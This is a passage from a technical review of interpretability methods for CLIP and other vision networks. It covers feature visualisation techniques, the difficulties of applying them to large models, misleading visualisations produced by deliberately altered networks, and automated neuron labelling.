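**Optimising in frequency space** changes the numbers that the program adjusts. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, in which slow waves make up broad areas of light and dark and fast waves supply the fine detail. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves, $z$, and converts them back to pixels:

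$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s\odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $s$ holds a scale for each wave, larger for slow waves than for fast ones. Under plain gradient ascent, the scale multiplies the gradient that reaches $z$, then multiplies the change in $z$ when it is converted back to the image. A fast wave with a tenth of a slow wave's scale therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. With Adam, which evens out the sizes of gradients, the ratio is closer to ten.

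Fast waves can still build up if the gradient keeps strengthening them, so this method preserves edges better than a penalty does. The change of variables affects which images the search reaches first, but not which image is best. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a similar change for colour, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. They couldn't tell whether the new variables only speed up the search or also steer it towards better images.

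A stronger constraint is to search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic results, but a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than the neuron. *SALVE* (2025) still draws the features of a sparse autoencoder with the older method of starting from noise, penalising roughness and applying random transformations. Other papers have looked for replacements. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of real images, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce their own biases.

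### Neurons with several facets

Even a noise-free image can mislead when a neuron has several facets. Inception v1 has a neuron that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. According to *Zoom In*, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines the two. An image optimised for the combined neuron mixes what activates both detectors, so it shows a dog with impossible geometry, unlike any photograph. One can still see from it that the neuron responds to dogs' heads.

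*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studied a grocery-store neuron in a classifier trained on ImageNet. The neuron responded to rows of fruit and vegetables, to a cashier indoors and to the shopfront seen from the car park. These facets have so little in common that a single image can't show them all coherently. According to Goh and colleagues, the search commonly either mixes the facets into nonsense or draws one and leaves out the rest. The second outcome is harder to notice because the image looks fine.

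Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the starting image. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, grouped them into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. For the "grocery store" class, starting from these averages gave separate images of produce and shopfronts. The network labelled some of the produce images "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". Neurons inside the network have no class label, so for each neuron they clustered the 1,000 images from a set of 50,000 that activated it most. The method therefore needs a dataset that already contains every facet of interest.

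Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimised several images at once and rewarded them for being different. For each image $p$, they computed a table $G^p$ that records which channels in a layer are active together:

$$G^p_{ij}=\sum_{\text{positions}}A^p_i\,A^p_j\qquad\qquad C=-\sum_p\sum_{q\neq p}\cos(G^p,G^q)$$

$A^p_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ at a given position. Summing over positions discards location, so moving a ball to another corner doesn't count as a difference, but changing its texture does. The program maximises the diversity term $C$ together with the neuron's activation.

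For one Inception neuron, a single visualisation had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A diverse set of visualisations included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the common factor was fur. Dataset images were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

The diversity term rewards any difference between images, so it can add unrelated objects, such as stray eyes. It also may not separate facets the way a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, a person might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the images may differ in some other way.

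### Steering towards a chosen facet

Facets are especially troublesome for multimodal neurons, which always have several. Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, which lets researchers choose the kind of image to draw. OpenAI's announcement showed facets for text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature.

The team first collected images of the theme, using two collections of portraits for faces and a database of labelled scenes for architecture, indoor scenes and nature. They then split the network in two at an intermediate layer. The lower part $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of activations $g(x)$, and the upper part $f$ turns that list into the activation of the chosen neuron, so $a(x)=f(g(x))$. Next, they trained a linear probe on $g(x)$ to tell images of the theme from ordinary ones. The probe is a list of weights $w$, one per activation, which are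 positive for activations that are evidence for the theme and negative for those that are evidence against it.

The obvious way to draw the neuron's text facet would be to maximise $f(g(x))+w^Tg(x)$, which is the neuron's activation plus the probe's score for text. But this objective rewards any text, whether or not it has anything to do with the neuron. Goh and colleagues maximise this instead:

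$$f(g(x))+w^T\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how strongly the neuron would respond to a small increase in each intermediate activation. Multiplying each activation by its gradient estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron's response. The probe scores these contributions rather than the raw activations, so text that does not affect the neuron scores zero.

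The effect is exact if $f$ is a plain weighted sum, $f(g)=\sum_i v_ig_i$. The gradient is then the list of weights $v$, and the objective becomes

$$\sum_i v_ig_i+\sum_i w_i\,g_i\,v_i=\sum_i(1+w_i)\,v_i\,g_i$$

Each contribution to the neuron is multiplied by $1+w_i$, which enlarges those that fit the theme and shrinks those that don't.

Take an invented Spider-Man neuron and three intermediate activations, for a webbed mask, the lettering "spider" and print of any kind. Let $f=2g_1+2g_2$, so the neuron ignores print in general and the gradient is (2, 2, 0). Let the text probe have weights (−1, 1, 2):

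| Image | $g(x)$ | Neuron alone | Neuron plus probe score | Faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man's mask | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| The word "spider" | (0, 2, 1) | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| A page of newsprint | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ordinary feature visualisation would draw the mask. Adding the raw probe score to the objective would give newsprint the highest score, even though newsprint doesn't activate the neuron at all. Only the faceted objective gives the word "spider" the highest score.

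In a real network $f$ is not a weighted sum, so the gradient changes with the image and the program must recompute it at every step. The formula is then an approximation, justified by its practical results. Goh and colleagues found that it gave far better images than adding the raw probe score, and they believe the gradient acts as a filter for the reason shown above. They also judged that using the same product of activation and gradient in the diversity term dramatically improved those images. For emotion neurons, the face facet shows smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock.

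A faceted image does not prove that the neuron has that facet. Suppose the invented neuron ignored lettering, with $f=2g_1$, and the probe gave the mask a weight of −0.5 instead of −1. The objective would reduce to $g_1$, and a search for the text facet would draw the mask. A viewer therefore needs to check that the finished image both fits the theme and activates the neuron strongly. The researcher also chooses the themes, so a facet that nobody thought of will not appear. Comparing CLIP models of different sizes adds a complication, because each model needs its own probe, trained at a comparable layer.

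### Searching for the text that fits a neuron

CLIP's text encoder allows a similar search over captions. Goh and colleagues began by simplifying the last step of the model. If one ignores where things are in the image, the match between an image and a caption is approximately

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^T\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{|x_{\text{img}}|\,|x_{\text{text}}|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image encoder's last-layer neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. To study one neuron, set its entry in $x_{\text{img}}$ to 1 and all the others to 0. The formula then gives every possible caption a score for that neuron alone.

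A program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel, so the team used hill climbing. Basic hill climbing means making a small change to the text, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating until no change helps.

The search results include "omg! ftheshockedcofphie" for a neuron that responds to shocked faces and "mason correctional corrections" for one that responds to prisons. The strings are partly gibberish because the score doesn't require text that a person would write. Unconstrained images are noisy for much the same reason. The team picked the published examples by hand from a set of 28, so they don't show how often the search succeeds.

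An optimised image shows what raises a neuron's activation, whereas the text search shows which captions the model favours when the neuron is active. The text search can therefore reveal a role that the image does not show. For example, the prison neuron also helps CLIP match images with the emotion "persecuted", and a neuron that responds mainly to question marks contributes to "curious".

The formula also works in reverse. Fixing a caption gives a weight for every image neuron, and the team used these weights to describe emotions as combinations of neurons. For example, "bored" came out as "relaxed" plus "grumpy". Because the formula is approximate, they tested it on the full model by feeding in a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight. This improved the match with the emotion word.

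OpenAI's Microscope catalogue includes text found this way for every neuron in RN50x4. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2025) later introduced a different automatic method for describing CLIP neurons in words, based on how each neuron affects the output through later attention heads.

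## Why feature visualisation fails on the largest models, and the attempted remedies

When OpenAI announced CLIP's multimodal neurons, it described feature visualisation as directly applicable to CLIP and demonstrated it on RN50x4. In the accompanying article, however, Goh and colleagues reported that they had found it hard to make the method work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that "remain unclear". They didn't name the models or describe how the images went wrong. The failure doesn't prove that the neurons of large models are harder to interpret, since the gradients or the settings could be the cause.

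### Candidate causes

The best-documented suspected cause is the choice of settings. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed the method in *Feature Visualization* on GoogLeNet (Inception v1), which has 6.8 million parameters, while RN50x64's image encoder has about 420 million. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that the usual fixed settings worked poorly on other networks. The best number of steps and weight for the diversity term varied by network and layer, and in extreme cases between two units in the same layer.

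The first authors judged by eye which values were best. Their largest network had 89 million parameters, about half as many as RN50x16's image encoder. Even after they tuned both settings for every unit, GoogLeNet's images remained among the most useful to people. These two settings therefore probably don't explain everything, although the team did not retune everything else in the recipe.

Depth could matter because the gradient passes back through every block, so small biases compound. If each block amplified fine patterns by 5% relative to coarse ones, the total amplification would be 3.6-fold over RN50x4's 26 blocks and 23-fold over RN50x64's 64. Fel and colleagues similarly suggest that favouring low frequencies, as frequency-space optimisation does, may stop working in very deep models. But they didn't vary depth alone, and one of their results is evidence against an effect of depth.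 In an experiment with 174 people, ResNet-50's outputs were no harder to predict than those of VGG16, an older network with about a third as many layers.

Higher input resolution plausibly makes the optimisation more likely to fail, though this has not been tested directly. An image for RN50x64 has 602,112 colour values, four times as many as one for RN50. Three quarters of the frequency components in a 448-pixel image are too fine for a 224-pixel image to represent, and fine components tend to turn into noise. Image size alone does not prevent the method from working, since Fel and colleagues optimised images 512 pixels wide, although their networks saw only resized crops.

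Neurons in larger models might also have more facets, which would give the search more ways to mix facets together or leave some out. Goh and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on whether the facets inhibit each other. But feature visualisation works on RN50x4, whose neurons also have many facets, so this could explain the failure only if the number of facets grows with model size. Nobody seems to have counted them. The closest evidence comes from OpenCLIP neurons without a match in another network. GPT-5.4 judged that fewer of these responded to a single feature in larger models.

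There is better evidence for fine adversarial patterns, which look like noise to a person but strongly affect the network. Fel and colleagues used the standard frequency-space method to generate ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The team did not find this excess with VGG or the much older LeNet.

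Zimmermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial patterns. People did significantly better with the resistant network's images. Since both networks have the same design and size, this is good evidence that sensitivity to fine patterns makes the images worse, but it doesn't show that large CLIP models are more sensitive than small ones.

Goh and colleagues studied ResNets, so the patch grid and attention of vision transformers can't explain the difficulty they had. CLIP's ResNets do use attention, but only after the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of a neuron in that layer doesn't pass through the attention.

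In transformers, large patches can leave noise in the visualisation. ViT-B/32 compresses the 3,072 colour values in each patch into a vector of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent patterns in each patch have no effect on the network. Their gradient is zero, so any of these patterns present in the starting noise stay in the image. Randomly shifting the image helps, because a pattern that has no effect in one alignment with the patch grid can affect the network in another. ViT-L/14 turns 588 values into 1,024, so it does not have to discard any patterns.

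| Candidate cause | Evidence so far | A comparison within CLIP that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned on GoogLeNet | Tested on networks of up to 89 million parameters | RN50x64 with the usual settings and with settings tuned for each neuron |
| Greater depth | Conjecture | RN50 and RN101 |
| Higher resolution | Conjecture | ViT-L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels |
| More facets per neuron | Conjecture | Clusters among natural exemplars at each size |
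| Adversarial fine patterns | Tested on ResNet-50 | Energy in fast waves for all five ResNets |
| Patch grid | Indirect, and only for transformers | ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 |

Researchers don't appear to have published any of the comparisons in the last column.

### Matching images across models

Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to compare nine networks without favouring any of them. Fixed settings would have given GoogLeNet an advantage, and choosing settings by eye for each network would have let the experimenters influence the result. They instead required every unit's images to meet the same standard of activation:

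1. The program records the unit's strongest and weakest activations on natural photographs.
2. It makes a batch of images without the diversity term and checks that they activate the unit more strongly than any photograph.
3. It adds the diversity term with a weight of 1, then multiplies the weight by 10 until the images no longer match the best photograph.
4. It makes six more attempts between the last weight that worked and the one that failed, halving the range each time, and keeps the largest weight that works.

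Suppose a unit's images stay strong enough up to a weight of 40. The program succeeds at 1 and 10 and fails at 100. If it then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it tries 55, 32.5, 43.75, 38.1, 40.9 and 39.5, and keeps 39.5. The images at that weight are the most varied set that still activates the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

The number of steps also has to vary, because a larger diversity weight slows the optimisation. According to the paper's appendix, each batch runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops once the average gradient size over a long window of steps is larger than in the previous window. In the main text, the stopping rule depends instead on the relative activation reached. Under either rule, the search over diversity weights enforces the same minimum activation.

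The procedure is slow. A batch took 2 to 90 minutes on one graphics card, so the ten batches in the example would take 20 minutes to 15 hours for a single unit. The computation needed for the diversity term grows with the square of the layer's width, so it is four times as large for RN50x64's last layer as for RN50's.

Equal activation also doesn't guarantee equally legible images, because a tangle of fine patterns can pass the test if it activates the unit strongly enough. For CLIP, the standard may be too low because the photographs came from ImageNet. Pictures of animals and household objects may never fully activate a neuron that responds to a politician or to printed words. The program could then accept a larger diversity weight than it would with photographs that activate the neuron more strongly. Using a set of photographs, drawings and rendered words would reduce this problem.

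The nine networks included two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 and one with a ViT-B. The team made feature visualisations only for the ResNet. The usual method produced incoherent images when they applied it to transformers, and they objected to a step in the main alternative.

### Drawing neurons in vision transformers

That alternative came from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*. A hidden unit in a transformer has one activation per patch, so they maximise the sum over patches. At each step, the program makes eight altered copies of the image and adjusts the original to suit all of them:

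$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left[\sum_p h_p\big(T_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(T_k(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $h_p$ is the chosen unit's activation at patch $p$, $T_k$ is the random alteration that makes copy $k$, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation, another measure of roughness. The penalty is weak, with $\lambda=0.00005$. Each alteration shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, randomly rescales and offsets its colour channels, and adds random noise to every pixel. The search takes 400 steps and at most 90 seconds.

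The choice of which units to visualise matters as much as the visualisation method. Ghiasi and colleagues first tried the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors that determine what information attention moves between patches. The images were mostly fine patterns, and those from early and deep layers looked alike. The hidden units of the feed-forward network gave much clearer images. In ViT-B/16, the keys, queries and values have 768 entries each, whereas the feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden units in each layer. The team suggests that each of the 768 entries has to represent many concepts, while the hidden units can represent them more separately.

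This fits the superposition hypothesis, but width isn't the only difference. The network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, but not to the individual entries of keys, queries or values, so training is less likely to align concepts with those entries. Comparing hidden units in transformers of different widths would help separate the two explanations.

Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 and to 38 vision transformers trained without captions. They paired each generated image with the ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated the same unit. In CLIP, they found units that responded to properties captions often describe. They did not see such units in transformers trained only as classifiers. One unit in the fifth layer responded to pictures made of several frames side by side, such as a "before and after" pair. Another responded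 to scenes viewed from above.

Deeper units responded to broader themes. For one unit in layer 10, the optimised image resembled skulls and tombstones, and the natural exemplars included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another unit, the optimised image showed a disco ball, and the exemplars included loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. These units resemble the multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets, but the team did not test whether they also respond to written words.

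Pairing a unit's optimised image with its exemplars can change how the unit is interpreted. One unit's optimised image showed a crowd of people, which suggested a crowd neuron, but its exemplars contained many copies of various objects, so the unit seems to respond to repetition. The team selected these examples for illustration and didn't report how many units were interpretable, so the examples can't show whether ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 differ in interpretability.

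Zimmermann and colleagues objected that adding so much noise amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

The published formula supports a milder reading. The program adds noise to copies of the image, not to the image itself, so the gradient still decides how the image changes. The noise blurs the unit's response. Suppose the response to one pixel value $x$ has a slowly varying part, $\sin x$, and a rapidly varying part, $\sin 10x$. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies $\sin kx$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. At the starting value of $\sigma=0.5$, the slow part keeps 88% of its size and the fast part keeps less than 0.001%. Adversarial patterns exploit rapid changes in the response, so blurring it would explain why the images improve.

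A drawback of the blurring is that the image shows what activates a smoothed version of the unit rather than the unit itself. Ghiasi and colleagues reduce the noise steadily to zero, but they also shrink the steps. With a tenth of the search left, the noise is down to 0.05 and the step size to about 2.4% of its starting value, so nearly all of the image has taken shape under heavy noise. Running the finished image through the network without noise, and comparing the unit's activation with its activations on the natural exemplars, would show how much this matters for a given unit.

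### Fixing the strength of each wave

Fel and colleagues took a different approach with Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO). A Fourier transform gives each wave in an image two numbers: a magnitude, which is the wave's strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the program adjust only the phases:

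$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad r=\text{average of }|\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

The optimisation changes only the phase $\varphi$ and keeps the magnitude $r$ fixed at values taken from photographs. High frequencies are weak in photographs, so they stay weak in the optimised image even when the gradient would otherwise amplify them.

The four-pixel strip from the previous section shows the effect. Its activation, $3x_1-x_2+3x_3-x_4$, equals four times the strip's average brightness plus eight times the strength of its stripes. Plain gradient ascent produced pure stripes, with an activation of 8. Suppose photographs typically have an average brightness of 0.5 and stripes of strength 0.05. If MACO fixes both at those values, the highest possible activation is $4\times0.5+8\times0.05=2.4$, of which stripes contribute only 0.4.

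MACO needs no roughness penalty and only two kinds of random change, which are small amounts of noise and crops covering about a quarter of the image. Fel and colleagues compared it with the standard frequency-space method, for which they used ten kinds of transformation. They drew 500 ImageNet classes with each of three networks: FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts several patch sizes), a ViT and ResNetV2. In each cell below, the standard method's result comes first and MACO's second:

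| Network | Distance from photographs of the class (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Average recognition by six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 → 1,473 | 250 → 231 | 40% → 81% |
| ViT | 1,817 → 1,097 | 258 → 242 | 40% → 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 → 1,248 | 318 → 313 | 38% → 91% |

The distance in the first column measures how far each image is from photographs of its class in the network's own activations. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the optimised images as a group with photographs. MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs, so it has an advantage on any measure of resemblance to them. Recognition by other classifiers is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the images contain features of the class that other networks also use. The ViT gained least on this measure.

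The team also removed MACO's components one at a time on FlexiViT. Without crops and noise, MACO's FID was 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the standard method without its transformations. Fixing the magnitudes therefore did little on its own to improve FID, and the improvement came from combining it with the random crops and noise. Crops and noise made the images look more natural but lowered the average class output from 11.7 to 5.1.

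In the experiment with 174 people, each trial showed two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden, and participants predicted which copy the network would respond to more strongly. MACO's visualisations raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 compared with no visualisations, depending on whether they included a mask that hid unimportant areas. The standard method gave no significant benefit. The ViT was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

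These measurements all concern outputs for ImageNet classes. Fel and colleagues also visualised hidden channels from several layers of FlexiViT and a ViT, but they didn't score those images or apply the method to CLIP. They acknowledge that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network, and that revealing an odd feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. Written words are a likely example in CLIP. Lettering has more sharp edges than most photographs, so using magnitudes averaged over photographs could make a neuron's text facet harder to visualise. Averaging the magnitudes over images of words instead would be a simple change to try.

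### The largest models with published images

*VITAL*, a later paper, includes class images for two bigger transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, which are classifiers with roughly 300 million parameters each. It describes MACO's images as highly repetitive and its own as cleaner, although all the methods it compares struggle with complex spatial arrangements. MACO's images reached 44% accuracy for ViT-L/16 and 25% for ViT-L/32. The two networks differ mainly in patch size, so the gap fits the idea that larger patches hide more of the image from the search. It could also reflect differences in how well each network learned its classes.

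*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same procedure, with 1,000 steps per image, to three convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16 transformer with about 86 million parameters. For the transformer's middle layers, the study visualises individual entries of the patch vectors instead of hidden units.

Neither work shows visualisations of a contrastive model. Feature visualisations of CLIP ViT-L or anything larger are hard to find in the 2025 and 2026 literature, and may not exist. The largest contrastive models on which a method has been demonstrated are therefore RN50x4 and ViT-B/32, whose image encoders have 87 and 88 million parameters. The image encoder of OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG is about 21 times as large. Goh and colleagues also published images from three unnamed CLIP models, which could be larger than RN50x4. The largest contrastive model whose visualisations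 have been tested with people, rather than only inspected by researchers, is the CLIP ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues used, which has about 38 million parameters in its image encoder.

Size alone doesn't seem to prevent feature visualisation, since *VITAL* produced recognisable images of classes with ViT-L. But class outputs are easier targets than hidden neurons. Their meanings are known, so a researcher can tell whether an image is right, and they mostly represent single kinds of object rather than themes that span photographs, drawings and words.

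### Clear images that mislead

Even if a method produced clear images for RN50x64, they might not be accurate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

Their "fooling circuit" starts with two units from the last layer of Inception v1, one for feathers ($F$) and one for doughnuts ($D$). A small added classifier, $E$, gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. It has an easy task, because optimised images look unlike photographs from the first noisy step to the last. A new unit $A$ combines them:

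$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $k$ is a very large constant. For a photograph, $E=1$, so the doughnut term vanishes and $A=F$. During feature visualisation, $E=0$, so the feather term vanishes and $A=D$. Unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows doughnuts. The team replaced all the visualisations in the last layer this way, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the method produced visualisations of the Mona Lisa.

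They achieved something similar in a ResNet-50, without using a classifier. Optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that activate only above the level photographs usually reach. These units therefore affect only the visualisations. Visualising any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

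Both tricks require someone to alter the network deliberately, so they matter most to an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues present them as a proof of concept, and nobody has suggested that CLIP contains such a circuit.

The team devised a check for ordinary networks. If an optimised image of a cat reflects how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations like those of cat photographs in the earlier layers too. They measured the similarity of activations in each layer of Inception v1 and rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

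Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence supports this only for class outputs in one network, using one visualisation method. Photographs also share general properties, such as lighting and backgrounds, that optimised images lack. A similarity score near 0 could therefore hide some similarity in the features that matter for the class. The result still shows that an image can activate a unit strongly through unusual intermediate processing.

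The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues applies more widely. A visualisation shows at best the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and reveals little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose two units depend only on how much fur an image contains, from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation rises in proportion to the fur, while the second's stays near 0 until the amount reaches 0.95 and then jumps to 1. Their visualisations are identical, but at 0.9 the first unit is almost fully active and the second is still near 0. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee better predictions of a unit's activation than always guessing the midpoint of its range.

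This describes the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks contain units that would mislead a careful reader. CLIP has at least one mild example, the "Ghana" neuron in RN50x4, whose medium activations mostly reflect ethnicity rather than national symbols.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, always alongside dataset images, and running their check on any new method. The check would need adapting for CLIP because a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" probably have little in common in the early layers, even though both activate the Spider-Man neuron. It should compare a text-facet image with pictures of words and a nature-facet image with photographs, using the same sets of pictures for every model size.

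## Naming neurons and attention heads with example images and text

Researchers can find natural exemplars for a CLIP model of any size just by running a dataset through it. But a person who spent one minute naming each of ViT-L's 98,304 neurons would need about 1,640 hours, so several teams have automated the naming. CLIP also has an advantage over most vision networks here because its image vector shares a space with captions, so anything that adds to that vector can be compared directly with words.

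### Labels from the strongest images

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use a CLIP model to name the neurons of another network. The method needs a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. The program does the following:

1. It encodes every picture and every word with CLIP and records the dot product of each pair.
2. It runs the same pictures through the network under study and records the neuron's activation for each, averaged over positions.
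3. It picks the word whose scores best fit the neuron's activations.

The rule used in the third step matters a great deal. Cosine similarity between the two lists works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the neuron. The best rule that Oikarinen and Weng tried uses only the 100 strongest pictures:

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_x\log\big[1-m(x)\,(1-p(t\mid x))\big]-\log p(t)$$

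Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to word $t$ for picture $x$. The weight $m(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the strongest picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. If every weight were 1, one mismatched picture could rule out a word that fits the other 99. With these weights, a mismatch lowers a word's score by at most 6.2 for the strongest picture and 3.5 for the hundredth.

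The last term lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in the layer. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in that layer, and the same neuron could get a different label in a wider layer. Comparing CLIP sizes would require calculating $p(t)$ once and using it for every model.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 classifier, whose correct names are known. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the method named 95% of the neurons correctly, compared with 16% for cosine similarity. Accuracy fell to 46% when the pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, yet the method still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons. A label can therefore be correct even if none of the pictures show the concept, although looking at those pictures can't confirm it.

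Hidden neurons have no official names to check the labels against. In a sample of 500 neurons, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average. Naming the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 took under four minutes on one graphics card, while an older method that needs images with every pixel labelled took more than four hours.

These tests used classifiers, but naming CLIP's own neurons raises two further problems. CLIP tends to match a picture of the printed word "spider" with the caption "spider", so a neuron that responds only to lettering could get the same label as one that responds only to the animal. The labeling model may also lack some finer concepts that a larger CLIP has learned. The larger model's neurons would then get vague labels and seem harder to interpret than they are.

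### Describing the whole range of activations

The top 100 pictures also leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of a ResNet-50 classifier to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the neuron most:

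| Photographs included | Share of the neuron's effect, average over all layers | Share in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Strongest 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Strongest 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Strongest 50% | 77% | 85% |

Each of the 100 strongest photographs matters about eight times as much as an average one, but 100 are too few to account for much of the total.

Their alternative is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

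$$\hat a(x)=\sum_c w_c\,p(c\mid x)$$

The predicted activation $\hat a(x)$ depends on the probability $p(c\mid x)$ that picture $x$ contains concept $c$. A SigLIP model estimates these probabilities. It is suitable because its yes-or-no training lets one picture score highly for several concepts, whereas CLIP's multiple-choice probabilities must add up to 1. A regression then finds promising concepts, and a search adds them one at a time until there are ten concepts or another would help too little.

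For example, suppose a neuron's description is 3 × "ski" + 1 × "dog". A photograph with a 0.9 probability of skis and no dog has a predicted activation of 2.7. A photograph of a dog indoors, with a 0.95 probability of a dog, has a predicted activation of 0.95, but would have a predicted activation of zero if the description were only "ski". One of ResNet-50's neurons is similar, responding most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods based on the top images missed the weaker responses.

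To score a description, a different SigLIP model uses it to predict the neuron's activation on 10,000 new photographs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The table gives averages over the last hidden layer of three classifiers:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect label | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

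A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and one of 0.22 for about 5%. The larger transformer's neurons were harder to describe, but its patches have four times the area of ViT-B/16's, so size may not be the cause. Neither network was trained on captions, as CLIP was. The same measurement on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 would be more informative, since both have versions trained on LAION-2B and their patches are nearly the same size.

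Oikarinen and Weng also replaced ResNet-50's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 0 means no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect, linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the better descriptions capture only a small part of what a neuron contributes.

The method takes about 4 seconds per neuron, plus a one-time half hour to process the photographs. At that rate, the last layer would take 2.3 hours for RN50 and 4.6 hours for RN50x64. All the neurons of a ViT-B would take 41 hours, and those of a ViT-L 4.6 days. The running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so it doesn't rule out large models.

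### Splitting the image vector between attention heads

Labels from images describe what activates a neuron, which may differ from what the neuron does to the model's output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the output instead. A CLIP vision transformer carries one extra vector alongside its patches, the class token, and turns it into the image vector at the end. Every layer adds something to the class token, so the image vector is a sum:

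$$u=Pz^0+\sum_l PA^l+\sum_l PF^l$$

Here $z^0$ is the class token at the start, $A^l$ and $F^l$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the matrix that maps the result into the space shared with text. (The full derivation also accounts for normalisation steps.) The attention terms split further, by head $h$ and patch $i$:

$$PA^l=\sum_h\sum_i\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

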